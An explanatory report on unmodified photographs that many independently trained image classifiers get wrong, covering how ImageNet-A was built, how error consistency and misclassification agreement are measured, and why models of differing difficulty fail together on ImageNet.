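# Unmodified photographs that many independently trained vision models get wrong

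## What a shared natural failure is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a picture shows. The best classifiers make few mistakes on standard tests. Yet many classifiers, including ones that different teams built and trained separately, mislabel some of the same ordinary, unedited photographs, which people recognise easily. For example, ResNet-50, a classifier that researchers often use for comparison, labels a photograph of a dragonfly near a yellow shovel "banana". *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tentatively attributes this to the shovel's colour. ResNet-50 also labels a photograph of a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains neither a pumpkin nor a carved face.

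Both photographs belong to ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled from pictures ResNet-50 had got wrong. ResNet-50's failure on them is therefore little evidence of a shared failure. But ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121, two networks of different design that were not used in the selection, each get fewer than 3% of the collection right. Researchers use the word "transfer" when images selected because one model gets them wrong are also misclassified by models not used in the selection.

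A classifier learns from a training set, a large collection of pictures with their correct labels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit those labels. Developers then evaluate the model on a test set of pictures not used in training. For more than a decade, the usual source of both sets has been ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the model's highest-ranked label is correct.

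Two designs, or architectures, dominate the field. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so that its early layers respond to edges and textures and its later layers combine these into larger patterns. ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others. Both designs tend to lose accuracy under distribution shift, meaning that the pictures a model is used on differ systematically from those it was trained on. ImageNet's test pictures tend to be simple close-ups, so a photograph of a dragonfly half hidden among garden tools differs from most of them.

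### Altered and unaltered images

The phrase "adversarial example" usually refers to a picture that an attacker has altered to make a model err. The attacker computes a small change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice. Synthetic corruptions also alter pictures, but nobody aims them at a particular model. *ImageNet-C* and *ImageNet-P* are the standard examples. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), researchers made both by applying 15 types of corruption, such as blur and weather effects, to existing ImageNet pictures.

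A natural adversarial example is an unmodified photograph that is clear to people but that a model misclassifies. It is called "adversarial" only because of how researchers select such photographs; no attacker is involved. When several models misclassify the same unmodified photograph, the cause must lie in the models, their training data, or the photograph and its label, rather than in a known alteration such as an attack or artificial noise.

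The line between unmodified and altered photographs is not perfectly clear. Some ImageNet-A photographs are foggy or out of focus, but they count as unmodified because the fog was in the scene and the blur came from the camera. Much of the research on how models' errors coincide uses altered pictures, such as line drawings derived from photographs. Those results are useful for showing how the measures behave, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary photographs.

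### Joint failure and the same wrong answer

If one model labels a photograph of a dragonfly "banana" and another labels it "umbrella", they have failed jointly. If both answer "banana", they have also given the same wrong answer. This distinction matters to anyone who runs several models side by side to catch errors, because comparing their answers can reveal a mistake only when the answers differ.

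Suppose five models vote on a picture, the label with the most votes wins, and three of the models are wrong. If those three give different labels, the correct label still wins with two votes. If all three answer "banana", that label wins three to two. When all five models are wrong, the operator can at least tell that there is a problem if their answers differ, but five identical answers look like confirmation.

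Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare shared model errors to students' wrong answers on a multiple-choice exam. Two students may miss the same question simply because it is hard. Repeatedly choosing the same wrong option is more informative, because it may mean that they share a misunderstanding or that the question invites a particular misreading. Likewise, models can repeatedly give the same wrong label because of something they learned in common or something misleading in the picture, and counting matching labels cannot distinguish these causes.

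### What chance alone would produce

Any two models will fail together on some pictures by coincidence, so a raw count of joint failures needs a yardstick. The independence baseline supplies one. Let the first model have accuracy a1 and the second a2. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be right on a share a1 × a2 of the pictures and both wrong on a share (1 − a1) × (1 − a2). Adding these gives the expected agreement:

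expected = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2)

In this formula, two models agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 82% of pictures, so high agreement alone doesn't show that models tend to fail on the same pictures.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this baseline into a measure that they call error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters, to the record of which pictures each model gets right:

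kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator is the agreement in excess of chance, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. Kappa is 0 when the two models' errors are independent, 1 when the models succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures, and negative when one model tends to succeed where the other fails.

In an invented example, two models, each 75% accurate, label 1,600 photographs and agree on 87.5% of them. Expected agreement is 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5%, so kappa is 0.25 / 0.375, about 0.67.

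| Outcome on 1,600 photographs | If errors were independent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 1,100 |
| Only the first right | 300 | 100 |
| Only the second right | 300 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 300 |

Joint failures rise from 6.25% of the photographs to 18.75%, although neither model has become less accurate. The second model is therefore less useful as a check on the first. It is right on only 100 of the 400 photographs that the first model gets wrong, whereas an independent model would be right on 300.

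*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two models are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed pattern. In the example, the second model would have to copy two of every three answers. This copying is hypothetical, and a common cause, such as a gap in training data that both models share, can produce the same pattern.

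Differences in difficulty can also produce a positive kappa. In another invented case, half the photographs are easy and every model gets them right, while on each of the others every model has a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy is again 75%. Although two models' errors are independent on any given photograph, the models agree on 75% of the whole set, which gives a kappa of 0.33. A positive kappa therefore shows that some photographs are harder than others for both models, but not why.

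If a picture is hard in general, people should get it wrong too. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with a brain-inspired design, had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. Human observers averaged 0.331 among themselves, and ResNet-50 reached only 0.068 with the humans. The networks were evidently failing on pictures that were hard for networks in particular. These images deliberately set shape against texture, so the gap may be narrower on ordinary photographs, but the result counts against the idea that shared errors merely reflect bad pictures.

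### Where kappa can mislead

Kappa ignores which wrong label a model gives. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement and so overstates how similar two models are. Their example is two models that are always wrong but give different wrong labels, and still score a perfect 1. Kappa is undefined in that case, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. But two models that are both right on the same single picture and wrong on all the others do score 1, whatever wrong labels they give.

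Accuracy also limits the range of kappa. For two models that are both 75% accurate, it can run from −0.33 to 1. At 95%, the lower limit is −0.05, because models with so few errors agree almost as often as expected by chance even if they share none of them. Unequal accuracies reduce the upper limit. For a model that is 95% accurate and one that is 75% accurate, kappa cannot exceed about 0.27, even if the weaker model makes every error the better one does. A low kappa between a strong and a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the two are safe to rely on together. If one model is perfect, kappa is 0 regardless of the other, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that a model must roughly match human accuracy to reach the highest possible consistency with human observers.

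Kappa is also noisy, because a handful of pictures can change it considerably on a small test set. Klein and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which means drawing pictures at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, recomputing kappa, repeating this many times, and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, that range still spans about 0.2 with 400 pictures. They advise using at least 1,000 pictures and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. When they applied the method to a well-known ranking of 52 models by consistency with people, every model's interval overlapped with that of the next model in the ranking. But the broad finding that people agree with one another more than models agree with people held up. Small gaps in kappa reported without an interval therefore probably don't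 deserve attention, though large ones do.

### Measuring the same wrong answer

Xu and colleagues proposed misclassification agreement to capture what kappa leaves out. It uses only the pictures that both models get wrong. It takes the share of these on which the two models give the same wrong label, then corrects that share for chance using the same formula as before. The chance level depends on how often each model gives each label on these pictures. If both models often answered "banana", for example, some of their answers would match by chance.

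In the invented example there were 300 joint failures. Suppose the two models give the same wrong label on 180 of them, and would do so on 3 by chance. Misclassification agreement is then (0.60 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.60. Another pair with the same kappa of 0.67 might match on only 15, which gives a misclassification agreement of about 0.04. A voting system could work far better with the second pair.

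The two measures can give different results. Xu and colleagues found many pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted pictures where accuracy was poor, and other pairs with the reverse. On photographs repainted with artistic textures, most pairs of models had much higher misclassification agreement than pairs of people did, but error consistency did not show this difference. On ImageNet-A, which is closer to this report's subject, misclassification agreement separated Inception, an older convolutional network, from most related networks more clearly than error consistency did.

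Misclassification agreement also has a weakness, because it is based only on joint failures. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) use both measures. They describe misclassification agreement as the stricter one and caution that it is less informative when errors are few. Accurate models tested on easy pictures may have too few joint failures for the measure to be useful.

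### How independent is "independently trained"?

Researchers call models independently trained when they come from separate training runs. The term covers very different situations. In the minimal case, a developer trains the same architecture on the same pictures again with a new random seed, the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the data. Geirhos and colleagues point to evidence that models that differ only in seed often differ substantially internally, but these differences need not lead to different mistakes.

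Models with different architectures share slightly fewer errors than models from the same family. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) reports that ResNets make errors similar to those of other ResNets trained in a similar manner, and that the same is true within the BiT family, although its test pictures were computer-generated. Geirhos and colleagues likewise found somewhat higher consistency within families than between them. But consistency was high for nearly all pairs, and the highest value they observed, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in family, depth and how their layers connect. They measured it on only 160 line drawings, so the exact figure is uncertain. All of these networks were trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that combining convolutional networks may help less than one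 would hope, since a combination gains most when its members' errors are independent.

Changing the training data goes further, at least in principle, because new data can remove a gap or a misleading association in the old data. The effect depends on how much the two datasets overlap, and pictures gathered from the same websites may share similar framing and subjects. A change of developer is even harder to interpret, because separate companies may differ in data, architecture and training method at once, or they may fine-tune the same pretrained network on the same public photographs.

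## ImageNet-A: photographs chosen against one network that defeat others

Researchers used to show that image classifiers are fragile by altering pictures, for example by adding noise. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted unaltered photographs that classifiers would also get wrong. They used adversarial filtration, which means collecting many pictures, running a chosen model on them and keeping only those it gets wrong. Language researchers already built test sets with related methods, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues nobody had yet collected images this way. They released ImageNet-A in 2019. The 2021 version of their paper, published at the computer vision conference CVPR, also covers newer designs such as vision transformers.

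### Choosing the photographs

The team first cut ImageNet's 1,000 classes down to 200 so that the mistakes they collected would be clearly serious. Confusing a Persian cat with a candle is plainly a fault, while confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier is little evidence of a poor classifier. They left out rare classes such as "snow leopard", classes whose objects had changed since 2012, such as "iPod", and classes that often serve as a backdrop, such as "valley". They also avoided overlapping classes, such as "bee", "bee house" and "honeycomb".

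Next they downloaded pictures of each class from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify photographs of wildlife. They relied on the labels and tags that users had supplied. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because some classes would have had no pictures left after the first round of filtering.

The team filtered the pictures with two ResNet-50s, both trained on the standard ImageNet training set. They trained one further on the 200 classes alone, and used only the relevant 200 of the other's 1,000 outputs. Each network labelled ten overlapping crops of every picture. The team discarded a picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Neither network therefore came close to labelling the surviving pictures correctly, and shifting the frame slightly would not have helped, although zooming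 in much further sometimes does.

Some confusions, such as that between Persian cats and lynxes, were far too common among the remaining photographs. The team wanted a wide variety of errors, so they drew up a shortlist in which no confusion appeared more than 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then reviewed the shortlist and kept the photographs that were clear and showed an object from only one class.

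For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The filter left 8,925, and a limit of 15 photographs per wrong label reduced these to 1,452. The students kept 80, about one in a thousand of those downloaded, though they could have kept hundreds more. Given the limit, the shortlist of 1,452 implies that the filter networks gave dragonflies at least 97 different wrong labels.

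Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could correctly label about 90% of the 7,500 photographs in the finished set. Those students knew the class list, and people unfamiliar with classes such as "lycaenid butterfly" would presumably do worse. Still, the estimate suggests that unclear pictures and bad labels can explain only about a tenth of the failures.

### Scores of models that took no part in the selection

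Classifiers usually get 90% or more of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes right. Hendrycks and colleagues obtained the scores below on ImageNet-A. All of these models learned from the standard 1,000-class ImageNet training set, even where their designs differ. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%.

| Model | Design | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | 1.77% |
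| VGG-19 | Convolutional network | 2.11% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional network | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, trained afresh | Same design as the filter networks | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | Deeper version of ResNet-50 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | ResNet with redesigned building blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | Vision transformer | 28.2% |

The retrained ResNet-50 is the cleanest comparison because it has the same design and training pictures as the filter networks, but its weights come from a separate training run. The filter networks score zero by construction. If the retrained network's errors had been independent of theirs, it should have done nearly as well as it does on other photographs of these classes. It got about one picture in fifty right, so the failures aren't specific to one set of weights.

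How well a network should be expected to do on ImageNet-A is uncertain, because its photographs also come from different sources than ImageNet's. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two image collections by the features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. They didn't report scores for a random, unfiltered sample of the downloads, which would have separated the effect of the new sources from that of the filter. But the filter removed 89% of the dragonfly downloads, usually because ResNet-50 classified at least one crop correctly or came close, so wildlife photographs from the web were evidently not too hard for it in general.

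*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the creators of ImageNet-A, defines transfer strictly. A model that was not used to select the photographs must do about as badly as the model that was. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 clearly meet this definition, but DeiT-base, which gets 28% of the pictures right, hardly does. Hendrycks and colleagues still count DeiT-base as a case of transfer, presumably because 28% is far below 90%. In this looser sense, transfer means only that a large share of the failures carries over.

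Even so, the photographs fooled a wider range of models than most computed attacks do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures altered to fool one model mostly fooled only models of the same family. Basart compares ImageNet-A to the work of a hypothetical "adversarial photographer", an attacker who chooses what to photograph and from where but changes no pixels. Nobody took these pictures to fool a model, but an attacker could collect similar ones without access to the target model.

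In a much larger, later survey, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran 962 publicly available models on ImageNet-A, and 801 of them scored below 30%. Many of those with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet scored almost zero. The survey includes many close relatives, such as the same network trained with slightly different recipes, so its results are far from 962 independent confirmations. Still, it shows that failure on these pictures was normal among the models people could download at the time. Models trained on web-scale data have since scored far higher.

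### What raised the scores and what did not

If the shared failures had a simple cause, a known remedy might fix them. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several remedies on ResNet-50, starting from the retrained network's accuracy of 2.17%.

Adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to tiny changes in pixels, reduced accuracy to 1.68%. Training on stylized images, which have the textures of paintings so that the network has to rely more on shape, added only 0.13 percentage points. This casts some doubt on the idea that texture explains most of the failures, since the same training helps a good deal against artificial corruptions. Other ways of varying the training pictures did slightly better. The best, CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, reached 7.3%.

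They also tested whether the models failed together because all had learned from the same pictures. Earlier research had suggested that networks trained on Places365, a large collection of scenes, develop more detectors for objects and fewer for textures. A ResNet-50 trained first on Places365 and then on ImageNet scored 1.56%, no improvement. This only partly tests the explanation, because the network still finished its training on ImageNet and may have picked up the same weaknesses there.

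Fine-tuning on ImageNet-A did not help either. The team trained the ResNet-50 on 80% of the collection and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy was below 2%, and the correct label was among its top five answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. If the photographs had shared one simple feature that caused the errors, the network could have learned it from the 6,000 training examples. But there were only about 30 examples per class, so the test can't rule out subtler common causes.

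Much more training data did help. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes, roughly ten times as many pictures as the standard training set. A ResNet-50 pretrained on it and then fine-tuned on standard ImageNet scored 11.41% on ImageNet-A.

Changes in design had a larger effect and required no additional data. Replacing ResNet-50's blocks with Res2Net blocks, which each process features at several scales, raised accuracy to 14.59%, and deeper versions exceeded 20%. DeiT-small, a vision transformer about the same size as Res2Net-50, scored 19.1%. Part of its lead may come from its training recipe, which includes Mixup, a picture-blending method that had raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points. Peychev and colleagues likewise found that, among the improvements across their 962 models, parameter count seemed to matter most.

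These experiments count against explaining the shared errors by the training set alone, because DeiT-base and AlexNet learned from the same labelled pictures, yet DeiT-base gets 16 times as many of these photographs right. A shared design can't be the whole explanation either, because the same ResNet-50 design improved about fivefold with more training data. Most likely, networks of limited capacity, trained on about a million fairly simple pictures, learned similar shortcuts, and both larger networks and larger datasets weakened some of them.

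### What the mistakes look like

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described the mistakes that kept recurring:

- Networks apply some labels too broadly. They label metal objects as sundials and thin radiating lines as harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders), and they confuse digital clocks with keyboards and calculators.
- They appear to rely too heavily on colour and texture. The team altered the colours of one photograph that a network had confidently labelled "banana", and the network then labelled it correctly.
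- They associate background objects with a class. Wood leads to "nail", snow to "shovel", a dumpster to "garbage truck", a leafy branch to "capuchin monkey", and a feeder to "hummingbird".
- Their answers can change erratically between similar pictures. Images of a swimming alligator drew the labels "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

The colour experiment is the strongest evidence here because the team changed one thing and the network's answer changed, though they showed this on only one photograph. The rest of the evidence is impressions from looking at pictures, plus heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the network's answer. The team didn't count how often each mistake occurs or check whether other networks fail on a given picture for the same reason as ResNet-50, as they would if the failures had a common cause.

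Peychev and colleagues use a program to sort errors automatically, starting with the most excusable kinds. Overlapping class definitions explain less than 0.8% of the errors on ImageNet-A, compared with up to 8.5% on ordinary ImageNet, so the careful choice of classes did reduce these errors. Confusions between similar classes explain up to 47% of the errors on animals and plants, compared with up to 88% on ordinary ImageNet. Spurious cues explain at most 6.2% of the errors on man-made objects. Even for the best models, about half of the errors fit none of the categories.

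The 6.2% probably understates the role of background. The program checks whether the predicted class often appears in pictures of the true class but is missing from this one. If a network labelled a porcupine on a leafy branch "capuchin monkey", the program would probably miss the branch's influence, because porcupines and capuchins rarely appear in the same picture. Some of the unexplained half may therefore come from the kind of shortcuts that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

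### ImageNet-O: confident labels for unfamiliar objects

Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set, ImageNet-O, to test whether a classifier's confidence drops when a picture shows something it has no label for. They removed the 1,000 standard classes from a larger collection, ImageNet-22K, and kept pictures to which a ResNet-50 gave one of the standard labels with high confidence. From these they chose 2,000 clear pictures by hand. One group shows *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not a standard class, although *Triceratops* is. They then mixed ImageNet-O with ordinary validation pictures and measured how well low confidence identifies the unfamiliar objects. The score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100% for perfect detection and about 16.67% for chance. The retrained ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, DenseNet-121 16.1%, AlexNet 15.4% and DeiT-base 24.8%. Three of the four scored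 slightly below chance, so running two of these networks and trusting the more confident one would give little protection on such pictures.

### What the filter can establish

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that vision models have shared weaknesses, because photographs chosen to defeat one network also defeat others. Filtered language examples had not transferred this reliably. They cite a study in which questions that defeated BERT, a language model from Google, did not reliably defeat GPT-1, an older and weaker model from OpenAI. One difference is that language researchers usually remove only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest.

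Later work on language found more mixed results. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four English test sets with each of 18 models in turn. They repeatedly trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and removed the questions that those classifiers usually got right. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the tests harder for every model. On one task, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, filtering with the strongest model left none above 45%. On some tasks, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the filtering model became stronger. Scores fell most for models built on the same pretrained network as the filtering model. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed.

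Two of these problems could affect ImageNet-A. The first is that the filter could penalise its own family, making ResNets look worse than they are. There is little sign of this, since VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 did almost exactly as badly as the retrained ResNet-50, although a modest penalty would be hard to see when every score is near zero. The second is disputed labels. Without the months of selection by hand, mislabelled or ambiguous pictures might have caused a good part of the joint failure.

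A more serious doubt is whether more accurate models share the weakness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) plots accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and finds a sharp bend at ResNet-50's own level, about 76%. Models below that level score close to chance. Above it, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Test sets built without a filter show no such bend. Models lose less accuracy on them at first, but later models recover it slowly. Filtering can therefore produce a set that is hard only for the models of its time. The same paper cites SWAG, a filtered language test of everyday reasoning, as another example. When researchers released SWAG, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%, but BERT scored 86% two months later.

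The bend also makes the failures of AlexNet and VGG-19 weaker evidence. Peychev and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a more accurate model's errors are typically a subset of a less accurate model's. If so, pictures that defeat ResNet-50 on every crop can be expected to defeat weaker networks too, whatever the reason for each failure. Models more accurate than ResNet-50 are a better test. ResNet-152 still missed 94% of the pictures and DeiT-base missed 72%, so more accurate models shared much of the weakness, but it faded quickly as models improved.

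The evidence supports a narrower claim than "vision models have shared weaknesses", but supports it well. Separately trained networks of the period failed together on thousands of photographs that people can recognize, far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty could explain some of this, but the photographs would have to be difficult for networks in particular, since the students could label about 90% of them.

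The collection can't show how often such photographs occur, because the filter kept only hard pictures, so an operator can't turn a score of 2% on ImageNet-A into an expected failure rate. The dragonfly counts give only loose limits on the share of downloads that were clear photographs and that both networks got wrong on every crop. That share is at most the 11% that passed the filter, an unknown share of which were unclear or wrongly tagged. It is at least the 0.1% that the students kept, and they could have kept more. A user who runs one network on one crop would also see failures on photographs that the filter removed.

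Filtering also removes the examples that the chosen model gets right. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that a filtered language test may no longer cover skills that the task requires, because the filtering model has mastered them. On ImageNet-A, a network that had lost the ability to recognise an ordinary close-up of a dragonfly might score no worse. The set is useful for finding failures that models share, but not for judging a model's overall reliability.

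### Whether the wrong labels match

Two networks that are each 2% accurate must both be wrong on at least 96% of the photographs. Accuracy doesn't measure whether they give the same wrong answer, and there is little published evidence on this for ImageNet-A.

Indirect evidence suggests that at least some of the wrong labels differ between models. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP (a model trained on web pictures and their captions), a copy of it fine-tuned on ImageNet, and a third model whose weights are the average of the other two. The averaged model correctly labelled a substantial number of pictures that both originals got wrong. To allow for random effects, they subtracted the pictures that only the averaged model got wrong. On ImageNet-A, the remaining share was larger than the averaged model's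 overall gain in accuracy over the better original.

Their explanation uses an invented example. A photograph shows a brown dog on grass. One model relies partly on the background and scores the labels "dog", "cow" and "camel" at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other relies partly on the colour of the fur and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined answer is "dog", which is correct. If both had answered "cow", each would have scored "cow" above "dog", and so would their average. Averaging two models' scores can therefore turn two wrong answers into a right one only if the wrong answers differ.

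That argument is exact for averaged scores but only approximate for averaged weights, which Lin and colleagues used on ImageNet-A. Their two models were also not independently trained, since one began as a copy of the other. The result therefore suggests that the two models sometimes give different wrong labels to the same ImageNet-A photograph, but it does not show how often this happens or what to expect from independently trained models.

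Lin and colleagues also tested the mechanism on artificial pictures of digits, each with 32 colour patches. During training, the colour of every patch corresponded to the digit. In one test, each patch had an 80% chance of taking a random colour instead. A single small network got 49% of the digits right, and combining the scores of 16 networks with different random starting values raised this to 65%. The networks had learned to rely on different patches, so their errors partly cancelled out. When all 32 patches had the same colour, there was only one misleading cue to learn, and combining 16 networks made almost no difference (27.8%, compared with 27.9% for one network).

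A direct count of matching labels on ImageNet-A would need careful interpretation because Hendrycks and colleagues allowed each confusion at most 15 times. This limit removed most instances of the most common confusions, such as those between Persian cats and lynxes. If different networks are also most likely to share those confusions, models will give the same wrong answer less often on ImageNet-A than on the hard photographs that people actually take.

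## The ImageNet validation set: images that all models get right or all get wrong

The ImageNet-A filter kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. The ImageNet validation set shows whether networks also fail together without such a filter. ImageNet's creators set aside its 50,000 photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, for testing and did not select them based on any network's mistakes. If filtering were the only reason for shared failure, joint failures on this set should be close to the independence baseline.

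### Agreement among 66 models

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks. To explain why years of testing on the same pictures had not made published scores misleading, they argued that the models resemble one another, so trying many of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than their number suggests.

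They compared all 2,145 possible pairs of models. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. These averages correspond to a kappa of about 0.6. The models had an average accuracy of 75.6%. If two models each had exactly that accuracy and matched in this way on 85% of the pictures, both would be wrong on about 17% of them, compared with 6% if their errors were independent.

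Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, used the same 66 models to measure how often the weaker model of a pair is right where the stronger one is wrong. This happened on less than 9% of the pictures for every pair, and on less than 5% for 76% of pairs. The share was smaller when the gap in accuracy was larger. For comparison, if two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent errors, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 14% of the pictures.

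If the stronger model is 80% accurate, the 5% of pictures that only the weaker model gets right make up a quarter of the stronger model's errors. But if the weaker model is 70% accurate, there are another 15% of pictures that only the stronger model gets right. When exactly one model is right, it is therefore the stronger one three times out of four, and a user who always trusts the stronger model gains nothing from the weaker one. Disagreement is still useful as a warning, but both models are wrong on most of the pictures the stronger model gets wrong, and they disagree on those only when they give different wrong labels.

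### Changing one thing at a time

The 66 models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which differences matter. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, varied the factors separately. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and then trained further networks that mostly differed from it in only one respect:

- the random starting weights, or the order of the training pictures
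- the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the learning rate or the batch size
- the length of training
- small random differences in how the graphics card carries out its calculations
- the amount of training data, which they cut in half
- the architecture, which they changed to DenseNet-121.

One condition combined several of these changes. Another compared two networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet's training set. Counting the original network, there were 13 conditions. Their average accuracies were all between 66% and 71%, so unequal accuracy barely limits kappa.

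Kappa was around 0.7 in every condition. Switching from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 made about as little difference as repeating the same training with only random variation from the graphics card. Meding and colleagues found similar results when they started from a VGG-11 or a DenseNet-121 instead.

Meding and colleagues then counted how many of 13 networks, one from each condition, got each picture right. They repeated the count with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible. These included a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network, a network that uses only small image patches, one trained on stylized pictures, one trained to resist attacks, and the web-trained CLIP. For this second group, they counted a picture as "wrong for all" if at least ten of the 11 models got it wrong.

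| Models | Right for all | Wrong for all | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 networks, if errors were independent and all pictures equally hard | 0.8% | almost 0% | 99.2% |
| 13 ResNet-18 variants | 48.2% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| 11 very different models, allowing one exception | 46.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |

The first row is calculated from the variants' average accuracy of 69%. If 13 networks with that accuracy made errors independently, they would all be wrong on less than one of the 50,000 pictures on average. The 13 variants were actually all wrong on about 7,150.

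The result for the 11 models is striking because they differ so much, but the exception for CLIP weakens it a little. An image that only CLIP gets right still counts as one that all models get wrong, so the 11.5% figure is not evidence that a web-trained model shares these failures.

Meding and colleagues also checked whether a more gradual spread of difficulty could explain the pattern. They simulated networks on a set with many easy pictures and progressively fewer harder ones, keeping the average accuracy the same. The simulation produced far too few pictures that all networks got right or all got wrong. To match the real counts, the distribution of difficulty has to be U-shaped, with most pictures either very easy or very hard.

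Finally, they removed the pictures that all networks got right or all got wrong and recalculated kappa on the rest. It fell sharply, in many cases towards zero. They conclude that the extreme pictures hide real differences between networks. Some fall was inevitable, because every pair of networks agrees on the removed pictures. Kappa could still have stayed high for pairs that kept agreeing on the rest, but most did not. For the ResNet-18 variants, the averages given above imply that a kappa of roughly 0.3 remained, so the intermediate pictures must also vary in difficulty. The hidden differences are of limited use to someone who runs two such networks side by side, since more than half of their joint failures are on pictures that all 13 get wrong.

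### How difficulty makes independent models fail together

Engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make flight-control software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote. The NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that such programs can fail together even if the teams have no contact. The same argument applies to image classifiers.

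Let d be the difficulty of an image, meaning the share of models in some population that get it wrong. Pick two models at random from that population. On an image of difficulty d, each fails with probability d. If their errors are independent once the image is fixed, both fail with probability d². Over the whole set, a single model's error rate p is the average of d, and the rate of joint failure is the average of d². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance, so

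P(both fail) = p² + Var(d)

The first term is the independence baseline. The variance is zero if all images are equally difficult and positive otherwise, so when some images are harder than others, two models drawn from the same population will on average fail together more often than the baseline predicts. Kappa for models drawn this way is Var(d) / (p × (1 − p)).

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 60% of images have difficulty 0, so every model gets them right. 25% have difficulty 0.5, and the remaining 15% have difficulty 1, so every model gets them wrong.

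| Share of images | Difficulty | One model fails | Two models both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 15% | 1 | 15% | 15% |
| All images | 0.275 on average | 27.5% | 21.25% |

Both models fail on 21.3% of the images, compared with the 7.6% (0.275²) expected if their errors were independent over the whole set. Kappa is about 0.69, close to the value that Meding and colleagues measured. The second model fails on 27.5% of all images, but on 77% of those that the first model got wrong.

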